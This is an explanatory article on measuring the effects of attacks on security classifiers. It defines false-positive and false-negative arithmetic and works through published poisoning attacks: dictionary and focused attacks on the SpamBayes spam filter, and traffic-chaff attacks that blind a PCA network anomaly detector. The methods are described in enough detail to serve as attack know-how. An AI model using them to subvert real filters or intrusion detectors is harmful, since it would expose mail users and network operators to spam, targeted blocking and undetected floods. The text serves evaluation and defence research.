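# Measuring whom an attack on a classifier hits, and how far it shifts false positives and false negatives

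## Error rates, thresholds and the kinds of attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or network traffic into intrusions and ordinary use. Many classifiers learn their sorting rule from labelled examples, and an attacker can exploit this in two ways. An *evasion attack* alters an input so that the trained classifier mislabels it. A *poisoning attack* alters the training data so that the classifier learns a bad rule and later mislabels inputs.

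Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies both, developed around security software. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes to the text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

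To describe what an attack did, one needs to know how widely it caused errors (on one chosen input, on a group, or on everything) and how much it changed the error rates compared with no attack. Papers use different terms and denominators for these, so the definitions come first.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A *positive* is an input of the kind the classifier is meant to catch, such as spam, malware or an intrusion. Every other input is a *negative*. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives that the classifier flags, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of positives that it misses. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true positive rate (TPR), is one minus the FNR. If a filter receives 1,000 spam messages and 2,000 legitimate ones, and flags 900 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, its FNR is 10%, its TPR is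 90% and its FPR is 1%.

A classifier usually computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold. The curve starts with the threshold above every score, where the classifier flags nothing and both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the rates rise until the classifier flags everything and both reach 100%. A good detector's curve climbs steeply near the left edge, while random guessing produces the diagonal.

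Papers often summarize the ROC curve by the area under it, which is larger when the classifier separates the two classes better. This area is a poor measure of an attack's effect because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. If an operator can tolerate false alarms on only one legitimate message in a thousand, only the far left of the curve matters, and an attack can greatly raise the FNR there while barely changing the total area. A useful report therefore gives both FPR and FNR at a stated threshold.

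### What evasion moves and what poisoning moves

Write s(x) for the score of an input x, and t for the threshold. An evasion attacker replaces x with an altered version whose score falls below t. The scoring rule s stays as it was, so every input that the attacker leaves alone keeps its score and its label. If the attacker alters only malicious inputs, the FPR at that threshold cannot move at all, and the whole damage lands in the FNR. (Someone able to alter legitimate inputs could push them over the threshold instead, but spammers rarely get to edit other people's mail.)

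Poisoning changes s, so inputs that the attacker never touched get new scores, and either error rate can rise or fall. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two attacks on Polygraph, a system that learned signatures for viruses that change their own code. In the "correlated outlier" attack, the attacker adds irrelevant features to malicious training examples. The system learns to associate those features with malice and blocks harmless traffic that has them, producing false positives. In the "red herring" attack, the attacker again plants irrelevant features, waits until the system has built them into its signature, and then drops them from later copies of the virus. The signature no longer matches those copies, producing false negatives.

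Evasion and poisoning attacks also need different baselines. To measure evasion, a researcher runs one trained classifier on the same inputs before and after they are altered. To measure poisoning, the researcher has to train a second classifier in the same way on clean data, and some of the difference between the two classifiers may come from randomness in training.

Some attacks involve both poisoning and evasion. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs that should evade detection. Error rates on ordinary inputs can then look normal while the classifier gets inputs with the pattern wrong. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* that if a detector keeps learning from live traffic, a successful evasion enters its records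 as legitimate traffic and makes the next one harder to catch. They still class this as evasion, since the poisoning is usually a by-product.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Much of the vocabulary for sorting attacks comes from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Huang and colleagues restated it in 2011, classifying attacks along three axes.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker can manipulate the training data. A causative attack does so, while an exploratory attack sends crafted inputs to the trained classifier or probes it for information. These are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion, respectively.

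An attack's *security violation* is the kind of harm it does. An integrity violation lets harmful inputs through as false negatives, an availability violation makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and a privacy violation extracts confidential information from the learner. Privacy violations don't have to involve a misclassification, so error rates do not measure them.

An attack's *specificity* ranges from targeted, where the attacker cares about one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate, where any error in a broad class will do. Huang and colleagues treat it as a continuous spectrum.

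Papers differ on which errors count as availability violations. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter through false positives, making it block so much legitimate mail that it became worthless. The 2011 list of definitions counts both false negatives and false positives under availability, but a paragraph later the same paper limits the term to harmless inputs that the filter blocks. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli write only that availability violations "can also" put legitimate inputs in the malicious class.

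The 2025 NIST edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, does not fix this problem. It defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to the system, which includes attacks that only slow a model down or increase its energy use. Its examples of availability poisoning include an attack on detectors for industrial control systems that leaves real attacks undetected, which is a false negative. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word "availability" in a paper's abstract which error rate changed.

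### Two meanings of "targeted"

Specificity has a worse problem, because work on image classifiers uses "targeted" differently. There, an attack is "targeted" when the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should output.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, kept the term *attack specificity* for the choice of inputs, from targeted to indiscriminate, and introduced a separate term, *error specificity*, for the choice of wrong label. An error-specific attacker wants one particular wrong label, while an error-generic attacker accepts any. Biggio and Roli use the same scheme. Both papers have a footnote warning that earlier work on evasion used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for what they call specific and generic errors.

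Someone attacking a program that reads handwritten digits makes two independent choices. The attacker may want one particular image of a 7 misread, or as many images as possible. In either case, the attacker may require that a 7 be read as a 1, or accept any wrong digit.

| Source | An attack is "targeted" if the attacker chooses | Contrasting term |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | one input or a few | indiscriminate |
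| Muñoz-González and colleagues; Biggio and Roli | a specific set of inputs | indiscriminate |
| Rosenberg and colleagues ("label-targeted") | the wrong label | label-indiscriminate |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on evasion | the wrong label | untargeted |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on poisoning | a small number of inputs | availability poisoning |

So the current NIST edition uses both meanings, a few pages apart. It also combines two of the Berkeley axes, since Vassilev and colleagues associate availability poisoning with indiscriminate damage and targeted poisoning with integrity. But Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes that blocks one chosen legitimate email, which they call a targeted availability attack. In the NIST scheme, this attack fits best under targeted poisoning, and therefore under integrity, although the error is a false positive.

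Muñoz-González and colleagues express error specificity in the attacker's objective. The attacker chooses poisoned training points by training the model with them included and measuring its loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) on a separate, clean validation set. An error-generic attacker maximises the loss against the true labels. An error-specific attacker changes the validation labels to the wrong answers it wants, keeps the true labels where it wants no damage, and minimises the loss against the resulting labels.

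With only two classes, error specificity disappears because there is only one wrong label for each input. A misclassified spam message, for example, can only be labelled "legitimate". Rosenberg and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of the current class raises the probability of the other. The attacker can still choose which inputs to target, and this choice determines the type of error, since errors on positives are always false negatives and errors on negatives are always false positives.

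This matters when someone applies a figure from image research to malware detection. Rosenberg and colleagues report that images altered to cause any error often cause errors in a second model that the attacker never saw, while images altered to produce one chosen label rarely produce that label in the second model. A low "targeted" success rate of this kind should not reassure the owner of a malware detector, because there is only one wrong label for any file.

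### From attack success rate to false negative rate

Most evasion papers report an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Converting ASR to a false negative rate (FNR) requires knowing the denominator.

Suppose the researchers attack only positives that the classifier detected to begin with, and leave the threshold alone. Of all positives, a share equal to the old FNR was already getting through. The remaining share, 1 − FNR, was detected, and the attack frees a fraction of it equal to the ASR. Adding the two gives

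FNR after = FNR before + (1 − FNR before) × ASR.

The true positive rate (TPR) after an attack equals the TPR before it times (1 − ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of previously detected positives that evade after the attack. Suppose a classifier detects 900 of 1,000 positives, and 450 of those 900 then evade it. The ASR is 450/900, or 50%, so the TPR falls from 90% to 90% × (1 − 50%) = 45%. The false negative rate rises from 10% to 10% + 90% × 50% = 55%.

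If the researchers instead count over all 1,000 positives, the 100 that the detector already missed count as successes, and the same experiment gives an ASR of 55% rather than 50%. The gap grows as the detector gets worse, so an attack on a weak detector can look strong because of misses it didn't cause. If the detector had caught only 600 of the 1,000 and half of those then evaded it, the ASR would be 50% over the caught positives and 70% over all positives.

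The formula also assumes that every detected positive is attacked. If only a fraction q is, and the attacked positives are otherwise typical, the last term becomes (1 − FNR before) × q × ASR. If one spammer in ten uses the method in the example, the FNR rises from 10% to 14.5%. This lower figure is the relevant one for predicting how much spam will get through next month, while the figure that assumes every detected positive is attacked is relevant to a determined attacker.

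Poisoning needs one more term. Because the scoring rule itself has changed, some positives that used to get through may now be caught, and one has to subtract them:

FNR after = FNR before + (1 − FNR before) × (share newly missed) − FNR before × (share newly caught).

The same calculation works for the FPR, with negatives in place of positives. A success rate that counts only newly missed inputs overstates the net shift.

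### Lowering the threshold, and what base rates do

A defender who sees detections drop can lower the threshold. Suppose the 450 evading inputs in the example now score just below it. Lowering the threshold until they are flagged again brings the FNR back to 10%, but it also flags harmless inputs with scores in that range, raising the FPR from 1% to, say, 8%. On the ROC plot, the attack first moved the operating point straight down, from 90% detection to 45% at the same FPR, and the defender then moved it up and to the right along the new, lower curve. Because changing the threshold can turn the loss from false negatives into false positives, comparisons between malware detectors usually hold the FPR equal.

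How much a rise from 1% to 8% matters depends on the *base rate*, the share of positives in the traffic. For example, a million inputs with one positive per thousand contain 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives.

| | TPR | FPR | Positives caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Under attack, same threshold | 45% | 1% | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
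| Under attack, lower threshold | 90% | 8% | 900 | 79,920 | 1.1% |

Even before the attack, only about 8% of the detector's alarms are real, although it catches nine in ten positives and flags only one in a hundred negatives. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, 99% of its alarms would be real. Both figures are correct, but only the 8% describes the alarms an analyst handles in practice.

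Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs labeled correctly, is an even worse measure here. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on this stream, compared with the detector's 99.0%. Losing 450 detections, half of what the detector used to catch, lowers accuracy by only 0.045 percentage points. FPR and FNR avoid this problem because each is calculated within a single class, so the mix of classes doesn't affect them.

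### How large a test must be

Small shifts in a rate take a surprising amount of data to see. A rate p measured on n inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A two-sided test at 5% significance reacts to departures beyond 1.96 standard errors, and to catch a true shift four times in five (80% power) the shift must exceed that mark by another 0.84. So a shift of size ε has to equal about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

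n ≈ 7.8 × p(1 − p)/ε².

*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how little an output monitor could detect. For a rate of 1% and a change of 0.1 percentage points, n is about 77,000 labelled inputs, but a detector in the field lacks labels.

The n inputs must all belong to the class whose error rate is being measured. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1% takes 77,000 negatives, which are usually easy to collect. Only about 280 positives are needed to detect a rise in the false negative rate from 10% to 15%, but if one input in a thousand is positive, someone would have to label about 280,000 inputs from the live stream to find them.

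The formula also treats the baseline as known. If researchers estimate both rates on separate samples, each sample must be about twice as large. Running both classifiers on the same inputs takes fewer inputs, because then only those whose label changed count toward the comparison. Variation between training runs remains under either design, and a poisoning study can measure it only by training several times.

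Detecting a shift statistically does not settle how large it must be to count as harm. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues offer an explicit rule. They study hardware faults, rather than altered inputs or training data, in detectors that classify programs from a processor's performance counters. They simulate circuit damage, such as a comparison stuck at one value or a flipped bit in a stored number, then compare recall and FPR with those of the intact detector on the same 7,400 instances. In one decision tree, the worst single fault reduced recall from 97.0% to 36.9%.

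The rule itself is easy enough to apply to attacks. After excluding faults that leave the detector without a well-formed output, the researchers classify a change as *evasion* if recall falls by 5 percentage points or more. If not, but the FPR rises by 5 points or more, the change is *denial of service*. If both rates move by less than 0.1 points, it is *silent*, and any other change is *degraded*. They check for evasion first because a fault that both lowers recall and raises the FPR still lets malware through. In the system they have in mind, a second program re-examines everything the detector flags, so a false alarm creates some extra work, while a miss results in a breach.

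The equal thresholds are harder to defend outside that system. On the million-input stream above, a 5-point fall in recall means 50 more missed positives, while a 5-point rise in FPR means about 50,000 more false alarms. The order of the checks can also hide a large rise in FPR, because a change that lowers recall by 6 points and raises FPR by 40 points is labelled evasion. Anyone who reuses the rule should report both shifts next to the label.

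The rule also misses narrow attacks. As Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues note of their silent faults, steady rates do not guarantee that every prediction stayed the same. If an attacker poisons a spam filter to block one chosen message, and the filter is tested on 10,000 legitimate ones, the FPR rises by 0.01 percentage points. Under the rule, that attack is silent, even though it achieved the attacker's goal. To measure such an attack, researchers must repeat it against many different targets and count how often the chosen message is misclassified.

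## The SpamBayes filter under a broad and a narrow attack

Nelson and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from mail its users have already received. One attack was meant to block legitimate mail in general, and the other to block a single message. Both exploit the same weakness, so they are easy to compare.

The researchers chose SpamBayes because it relies on machine learning alone and had over 700,000 downloads. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the same work, lists other filters that use the same learning algorithm, including BogoFilter and the one in Mozilla's Thunderbird. How much an attack harms each filter depends on what else that filter checks.

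The attacks assume that an organisation regularly retrains its filter, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write any message body but cannot control the headers, and every attack email enters the training data labelled as spam. That label is correct, so careful labelling by hand does not stop the attack.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into *tokens*, which are mostly words but also pieces of headers and web addresses. It records whether a token occurs in an email, not how often. Let a be the share of spam training emails that contain the token w, and b the share of legitimate ones, which spam researchers call *ham*. The raw score of the token is

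P(w) = a / (a + b).

A word that occurs once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1 on almost no evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls scores toward 0.5, and pulls harder when fewer emails contain the word. With the default settings, if n training emails contain w, the smoothed score is

f(w) = (0.5 + n × P(w)) / (1 + n).

To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent statistical tests. For k tokens, it adds up −2 ln f(w) and computes the probability that a chi-square variable with 2k degrees of freedom exceeds the sum. This probability, S, is near 1 when the tokens point to spam. The same calculation with 1 − f(w) gives H, which is near 1 when they point to ham. The message score is

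I = (1 + S − H) / 2.

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A message with strong evidence for both ham and spam gets a low S and a low H, so its I is about 0.5 and it is labeled unsure. An attacker who poisons only some of a message's words often gets this result.

Rare words are easier to poison than common ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a rare word occurs in 10 of the ham messages and in no spam. Its score is about 0.05. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails containing the word, its score rises to about 0.90. The same attack on a common word that occurs in 2,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages raises its score only from 0.33 to 0.35. Huang and colleagues explain that the attacker therefore faces a tradeoff, because the rare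 words that are easiest to shift are also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked.

### Two thresholds and two false positive rates

SpamBayes has two thresholds, so it has two FPRs. The first is the share of ham it labels spam (scores above 0.9), and the second is the share it labels either spam or unsure (scores above 0.15).

Which rate matters depends on how the mail program handles unsure messages. Some programs put them in a separate folder, where the user may overlook them, while others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues plot both rates. They consider unsure ham nearly as bad as ham labelled spam, because a filter that was unsure about everything would save its user no time. But in *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues describe most practical systems as separating messages into only two groups, spam that the user never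 sees and everything else. Unsure messages fall in the second group, so unsure ham would not count as an error.

Barreno and colleagues also give a full breakdown for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, in which attack emails make up 1% of the training data. Aspell and Usenet are two word lists that the attacker might use, and the "optimal" attack includes every possible token.

| Training data | Ham labelled ham / unsure / spam | Spam labelled ham / unsure / spam |
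|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97% / 2.5% / 0% | 2.6% / 18% / 80% |
| Aspell attack | 66% / 23% / 12% | 0% / 1.6% / 98% |
| Usenet attack | 47% / 29% / 24% | 0% / 0.9% / 99% |
| Optimal attack | 4.6% / 12% / 83% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

The Usenet attack raises the false positive rate (FPR) from 0% to 24% at the upper threshold and from 2.5% to 53% at the lower one. Without the threshold, "the false positive rate" could refer to either result.

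The attack also makes the filter catch more spam. In this table, the false negative rate at the upper threshold falls from about 20% to about 2% or less, although Nelson and colleagues found the effect on spam "marginal" and so plotted results only for ham. Because of this gain, overall accuracy understates the damage to ham. If half the mail is spam and "unsure" counts as wrong, the Aspell attack lowers accuracy from about 88% to 82%, while the share of ham that the filter recognises falls from 97% to 66%.

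### One attack with different knowledge

Nelson and colleagues derive both attacks from the same problem. The attacker writes one email, the victim trains on it as spam, and then a legitimate message arrives. The attacker does not know exactly what this message will contain, but has a probability for each word. The attacker wants to choose the email that gives that message the highest expected spam score.

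In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack email does not change the score of any other word, except for a small effect shared by all the words left out. Raising a word's score also generally raises the score of a message that contains it. The attacker should therefore include every word that might occur in the next message.

If the attacker knows nothing about the message, the best attack email would contain every possible word. No one can send such an email, so the *dictionary attack* approximates it with a whole dictionary. The *focused attack* is for an attacker who knows exactly which words the message will contain, and it needs only those words. A company might use it to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, by sending the customer junk mail full of the rival's name, products and employees.

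Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), later qualified the second property. SpamBayes uses only the tokens with the most extreme scores in a message, so changing one score can change which tokens count, and raising a word's score does not always raise the message's score. The derivation is therefore an approximation, though a good guide to what works.

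The focused attacker's objective contains no penalty for errors on other mail. A dictionary email would block the rival's bid just as well as an email with only the bid's own words, but the attacker prefers the shorter email because it is easier to send and harder to notice. In the Berkeley taxonomy, the focused attack is targeted and the dictionary attack is indiscriminate. These labels describe what each attacker wants, so the spread of the errors still has to be measured.

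### The dictionary attack in practice

Nelson and colleagues drew mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 emails and was built by adding spam to messages from Enron. They used inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. For ten-fold cross-validation, they divided the messages into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. They compared each poisoned filter with a clean control.

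The experiments used two word lists besides the simulated optimal attack. One was the GNU Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of ham.

Nelson's thesis reports "overall" misclassification rates of 37% for the Usenet list, 18% for the Aspell list and 96% for the optimal attack. The word "overall" suggests that these rates include ham classified as unsure. The Usenet list does better than the Aspell list partly because it contains slang and misspellings. Most words in both lists are wasted, since only about 26,600 of the Usenet words and 16,100 of the Aspell words occur in the TREC corpus.

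These rates are well below those in the 1,000-message inboxes above, where the Usenet attack affected 53% of ham and Aspell about 35%, although attack emails were 1% of the training data in both experiments. Nelson found that changing the inbox from 10,000 messages to 2,000 made little difference. The 1,000-message inboxes came from a separate experiment, and the sources do not explain the gap. The same 1% share of attack emails can therefore do different amounts of damage, even with the same filter and corpus.

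Nelson and colleagues conclude that the attack makes SpamBayes unusable, since most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. If users turned the filter off, the spammer would profit because all spam would get through. This conclusion about users is plausible, but the experiment measured only the filter's errors.

### Moving the thresholds

If poisoning raised all scores by a similar amount, ham would still score lower than spam, and new thresholds could separate the two again. Nelson and colleagues tested this idea, the *dynamic threshold defence*, by training a filter on half of the training set, scoring the other half with it, and choosing both thresholds from those scores.

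A filter with a single threshold at t would miss the spam that scores below t and wrongly flag the ham that scores above it. The lower threshold was the t at which missed spam made up 5% of these errors, and the upper threshold was the t at which it made up 95%. A second version used 10% and 90%. Both versions fix the balance between the two kinds of error but don't limit how many errors there are.

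Under the dictionary attack, the defended filter never labelled ham as spam and labelled only a moderate share of it unsure. But it also labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox. At the upper threshold, the defence therefore brings the false positive rate down to zero and the false negative rate close to 100%. The graph for ham is not enough to judge the defence, because a filter that labels almost nothing as spam will rarely label ham as spam.

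So the attack did not shift every score equally, or at least this rule could not undo the shift. Nelson and colleagues called the result preliminary and planned to try other thresholds.

### Counting the budget in messages or words

The 1% figure is a share of messages, and a dictionary email contains far more tokens than an ordinary one. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original training set, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. The attacker therefore supplied about 86% of all tokens in the Usenet case. At 101 emails, or 1% of the messages, the filter misclassified 36% of ham, and the attacker's share of tokens was still about three quarters.

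Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the number of messages is the more visible feature. That seems doubtful for these emails. Their figures imply that ordinary messages in the corpus averaged fewer than 300 tokens, and Nelson's thesis reports that fewer than 1% of ham messages had more than 5,000. A simple size limit would catch a message with 90,000 tokens.

The attacker could split the list across smaller emails, as Nelson points out, but this saves no tokens and requires more emails. SpamBayes counts how many emails contain each word, so an attacker limited to 5,000 words per email would need 18 emails to raise every word's count by one. Including every word in 101 emails would take 1,818 emails, about 15% of the enlarged training set instead of 1%.

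An attacker can use fewer words by choosing them better. With only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, 101 attack emails made the filter misclassify 19% of ham, slightly more than with the Aspell list, which has four times as many words. At 204 emails, the attack with the shorter list contained 1.8 times as many tokens as the original data.

The number of messages and the number of tokens measure different parts of the attack. Adding emails raises each word's score, and adding words to each email lets the attack reach more of the victim's mail. A focused attack needs far fewer words. In Nelson's experiments its emails were about the size of ordinary ones, so a budget of 1% of messages was also roughly 1% of tokens.

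### The focused attack in practice

Nelson and colleagues tested the focused attack on 20 randomly chosen ham messages, using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. To simulate an attacker who knows only part of the target message, they gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word correctly. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the label of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and a 50% chance, it changed the label of 32%.

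The paper describes the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. Barreno, one of the same researchers, repeats both figures in the May 2008 thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, but for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 would be 3%. The thesis also lists an inbox of 2,000 among its parameters, and 300 would be 15% of that. Perhaps the percentage comes from an earlier version of the experiment. Without the original set-up, the budget behind the 60% result remains uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

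The success rates also changed from one account to the next:

| Source | Inbox | Attack emails | Target words known | Targets no longer labelled ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 | 300 | 30% | 60% |
| Nelson and colleagues | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | 32% |
| Barreno | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Nelson | 10,000 | 101 | 50% | over 90% |
| Barreno and colleagues | about 1,000 | 1% of training data | 30% | 70% |
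| Barreno and colleagues | about 1,000 | 1% of training data | 50% | 94% |

Nelson's thesis gives two reasons for the higher rates. The later experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's words, where the first had left the share to chance, and they used only targets with more than 100 tokens. The second change alters the denominator, since short messages no longer count. It may not explain much of the increase, however, because Barreno does not mention a length rule and already reports nearly 100%. (Barreno's inbox size is itself uncertain: the text says 5,000, but the caption of the graph it describes says 10,000.)

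In many of these successes, the filter only labelled the target "unsure". In Barreno and colleagues' tests on small inboxes, when the attacker knew 30% of the words, the filter labelled 65% of the targets unsure and only 5% spam. This attack almost always fails if the victim's mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox. When the attacker knew 90% of the words, the filter labelled 79% of the targets spam and the rest unsure.

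### Was the focused attack narrow?

The published results for the focused attack cover only the targets. The 2008 paper and Barreno's thesis list the test set size for this attack as "N/A". Nelson's thesis lists test sets of 200 and 1,000 messages but also reports results only for the targets. None of the three gives the error rate on the victim's other ham, so none shows directly that the attack left that ham unaffected.

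Nelson and colleagues plotted the scores of individual words before and after the attack for three target emails. Words in the attack emails usually rose a lot, while other words fell slightly. They fell because the scoring formula uses the share of spam that contains a word, and the attack adds spam without those words. Ham that has nothing in common with the target should therefore become a little safer. The mail at risk should be ham that shares the target's rarer words, such as other messages about the same bid, which the victim may well care about too.

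The researchers' proposed defence, *Reject On Negative Impact* (RONI), gives better evidence. It tests each candidate training email by training one small filter with it and one without it, then comparing their errors on a sample of labelled mail. If the email causes too many new errors, RONI rejects it. The sample contains the attacker's target only by chance, so RONI in effect measures the damage to other mail.

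In the 2008 version, each small filter learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the researchers averaged the results over five random draws. Every dictionary email reduced the average number of correctly labelled ham messages by at least 6.8. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by 4.4, so a cut-off between the two values caught every dictionary email with no false alarms. This measure did not separate focused emails from ordinary spam.

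Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with training sets of 100 messages. They rejected an email if its effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of known mail. RONI again caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected 3.1% of ordinary spam. It rejected 7% of focused emails when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even in that last case, the filter mislabelled 79% of the targets after RONI had removed the emails it rejected.

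These figures support the claim that the focused attack is much narrower than the dictionary attack, but it may still harm other mail. An email with all of the target's words was about eight times as likely to fail the RONI test as ordinary spam. RONI also tests one email at a time, while a focused attack uses a hundred or more with overlapping words, so damage too small to notice from one email could add up across the set.

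## A network anomaly detector trained on polluted traffic

Both attacks on SpamBayes raised the false positive rate (FPR). *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), by several of the same Berkeley researchers, examines poisoning that raises a detector's false negative rate (FNR). The attacker plans a *denial-of-service attack*, a flood of traffic that overwhelms a victim. To get the flood across an internet provider's network without raising an alarm, the attacker first pollutes the traffic that the provider's detector learns from. A positive is a five-minute period that contains a flood, and a false negative is a flood that raises no alarm.

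### How the detector learns normal traffic

The researchers used 2004 traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites in the United States. A *flow* is the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, and Abilene had 144 of them. The detector measures only the total volume on each of 54 links: the 15 connections between sites, counted once in each direction, plus one link into and one out of every site. It takes a reading every five minutes, or 2,016 a week.

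The 54 volumes tend to rise and fall together, for example between day and night. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the patterns of joint movement that account for most of the variation. The detector keeps the top four patterns and splits each new reading into a part these patterns can reproduce and a remainder, the *residual*. If the squared size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The provider retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out readings it flagged.

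A flood raises the volume on every link along one flow's route and no others. The top four patterns normally can't reproduce such a change, so the residual is large. The attack turns this change into one of the patterns that the detector treats as normal.

The attacker sends extra traffic, or *chaff*, along the chosen flow throughout the training week. The chaff has to vary, because PCA subtracts each link's average, which would remove a steady extra load. Suppose the attacker adds c units of traffic in a random half of the periods, on a flow that crosses L links. Traffic rises on all L links together, so the variance along the flow's pattern grows by Lc²/4, and doubling the chaff quadruples the added variance. With enough chaff, one of the top four patterns shifts towards the flow's pattern, and a later flood on that flow leaves only a small residual.

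### What the attacker knows

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers. The *uninformed* attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. The *locally informed* attacker can measure the traffic on the link where the flow enters the network, and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, with more chaff at higher peaks. Raising only the peaks adds more variance for the same volume of chaff.

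The *globally informed* attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. The researchers call these powers unrealistic and include them to find the limits of the method. Even this attacker does best by adding chaff only to the links the target flow crosses.

The researchers trained the detector on week 20 of the Abilene data, with chaff added, and tested it on week 21. They simulated a flood by replacing one flow's volume in one period with a large value, which was the same for every flow. They did this for each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 periods, giving about 290,000 floods.

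Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the false negative rate (FNR) rose to 28% for the locally informed attacker and 38% for the globally informed one. The locally informed attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach an FNR of 50%, and the globally informed attacker had to raise it by 30% to reach 90%. The uninformed attacker gained the least.

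These rates are less certain than they look from the number of test floods, because all the floods have the same size and come from one week on one network. The researchers picked weeks 20 and 21 because the clean detector had its lowest FNR there. The shift from that baseline might differ in a week when the clean detector missed more floods.

Sources describe the result as different multiples. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported a sixfold rise, from 4% to 24%, for the same 10% of added traffic. *ANTIDOTE* calls its own increase nearly eightfold, while Rubinstein's doctoral thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, calls it sevenfold. The baseline is so small that rounding it changes the multiple (28% is 7.6 times 3.67% but only 7 times 4%), so it is safer to give the rates before and after the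 attack.

The 10% budget is a percentage of all traffic on the links, not of the target flow's traffic. Huang and colleagues explain that a few "elephant" flows carry most of the traffic in such a network, while many "mouse" flows are almost empty most of the time. If a flow supplies 1% of the traffic on its links, raising the links' traffic by 10% means increasing the flow to eleven times its usual volume. A provider that checked individual flows might easily notice this.

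This 10% is also not comparable to the 1% of messages in the SpamBayes attack. Huang and colleagues point out that a spammer fully controls a few training examples, whereas this attacker changes many readings by a limited amount and fully controls none, because every reading includes other users' traffic.

### A worse detector or a higher threshold

Retraining changes the threshold as well as the four patterns, because the detector computes both from the same week of traffic. If the FNR rises, the poisoned detector may have become worse at telling floods from normal traffic, or its threshold may just be too high. In the second case, it separates the two as well as before, and the operator could fix the problem by lowering the threshold. The FNR alone can't show which happened, but the ROC curve can, because it covers every threshold.

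Rubinstein and colleagues computed these curves for the locally informed attacker. For each level of chaff from 5% to 50%, they trained 144 detectors, each with a different flow poisoned, and averaged the detection rates at each FPR. With 10% chaff, the average curve was much worse than the clean one. With 20%, it was close to that of random guessing. The detector itself had become worse, so on average no choice of threshold would have restored its performance.

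At the thresholds the detector used, both the detection rate and the false positive rate fell as the chaff increased, so an operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

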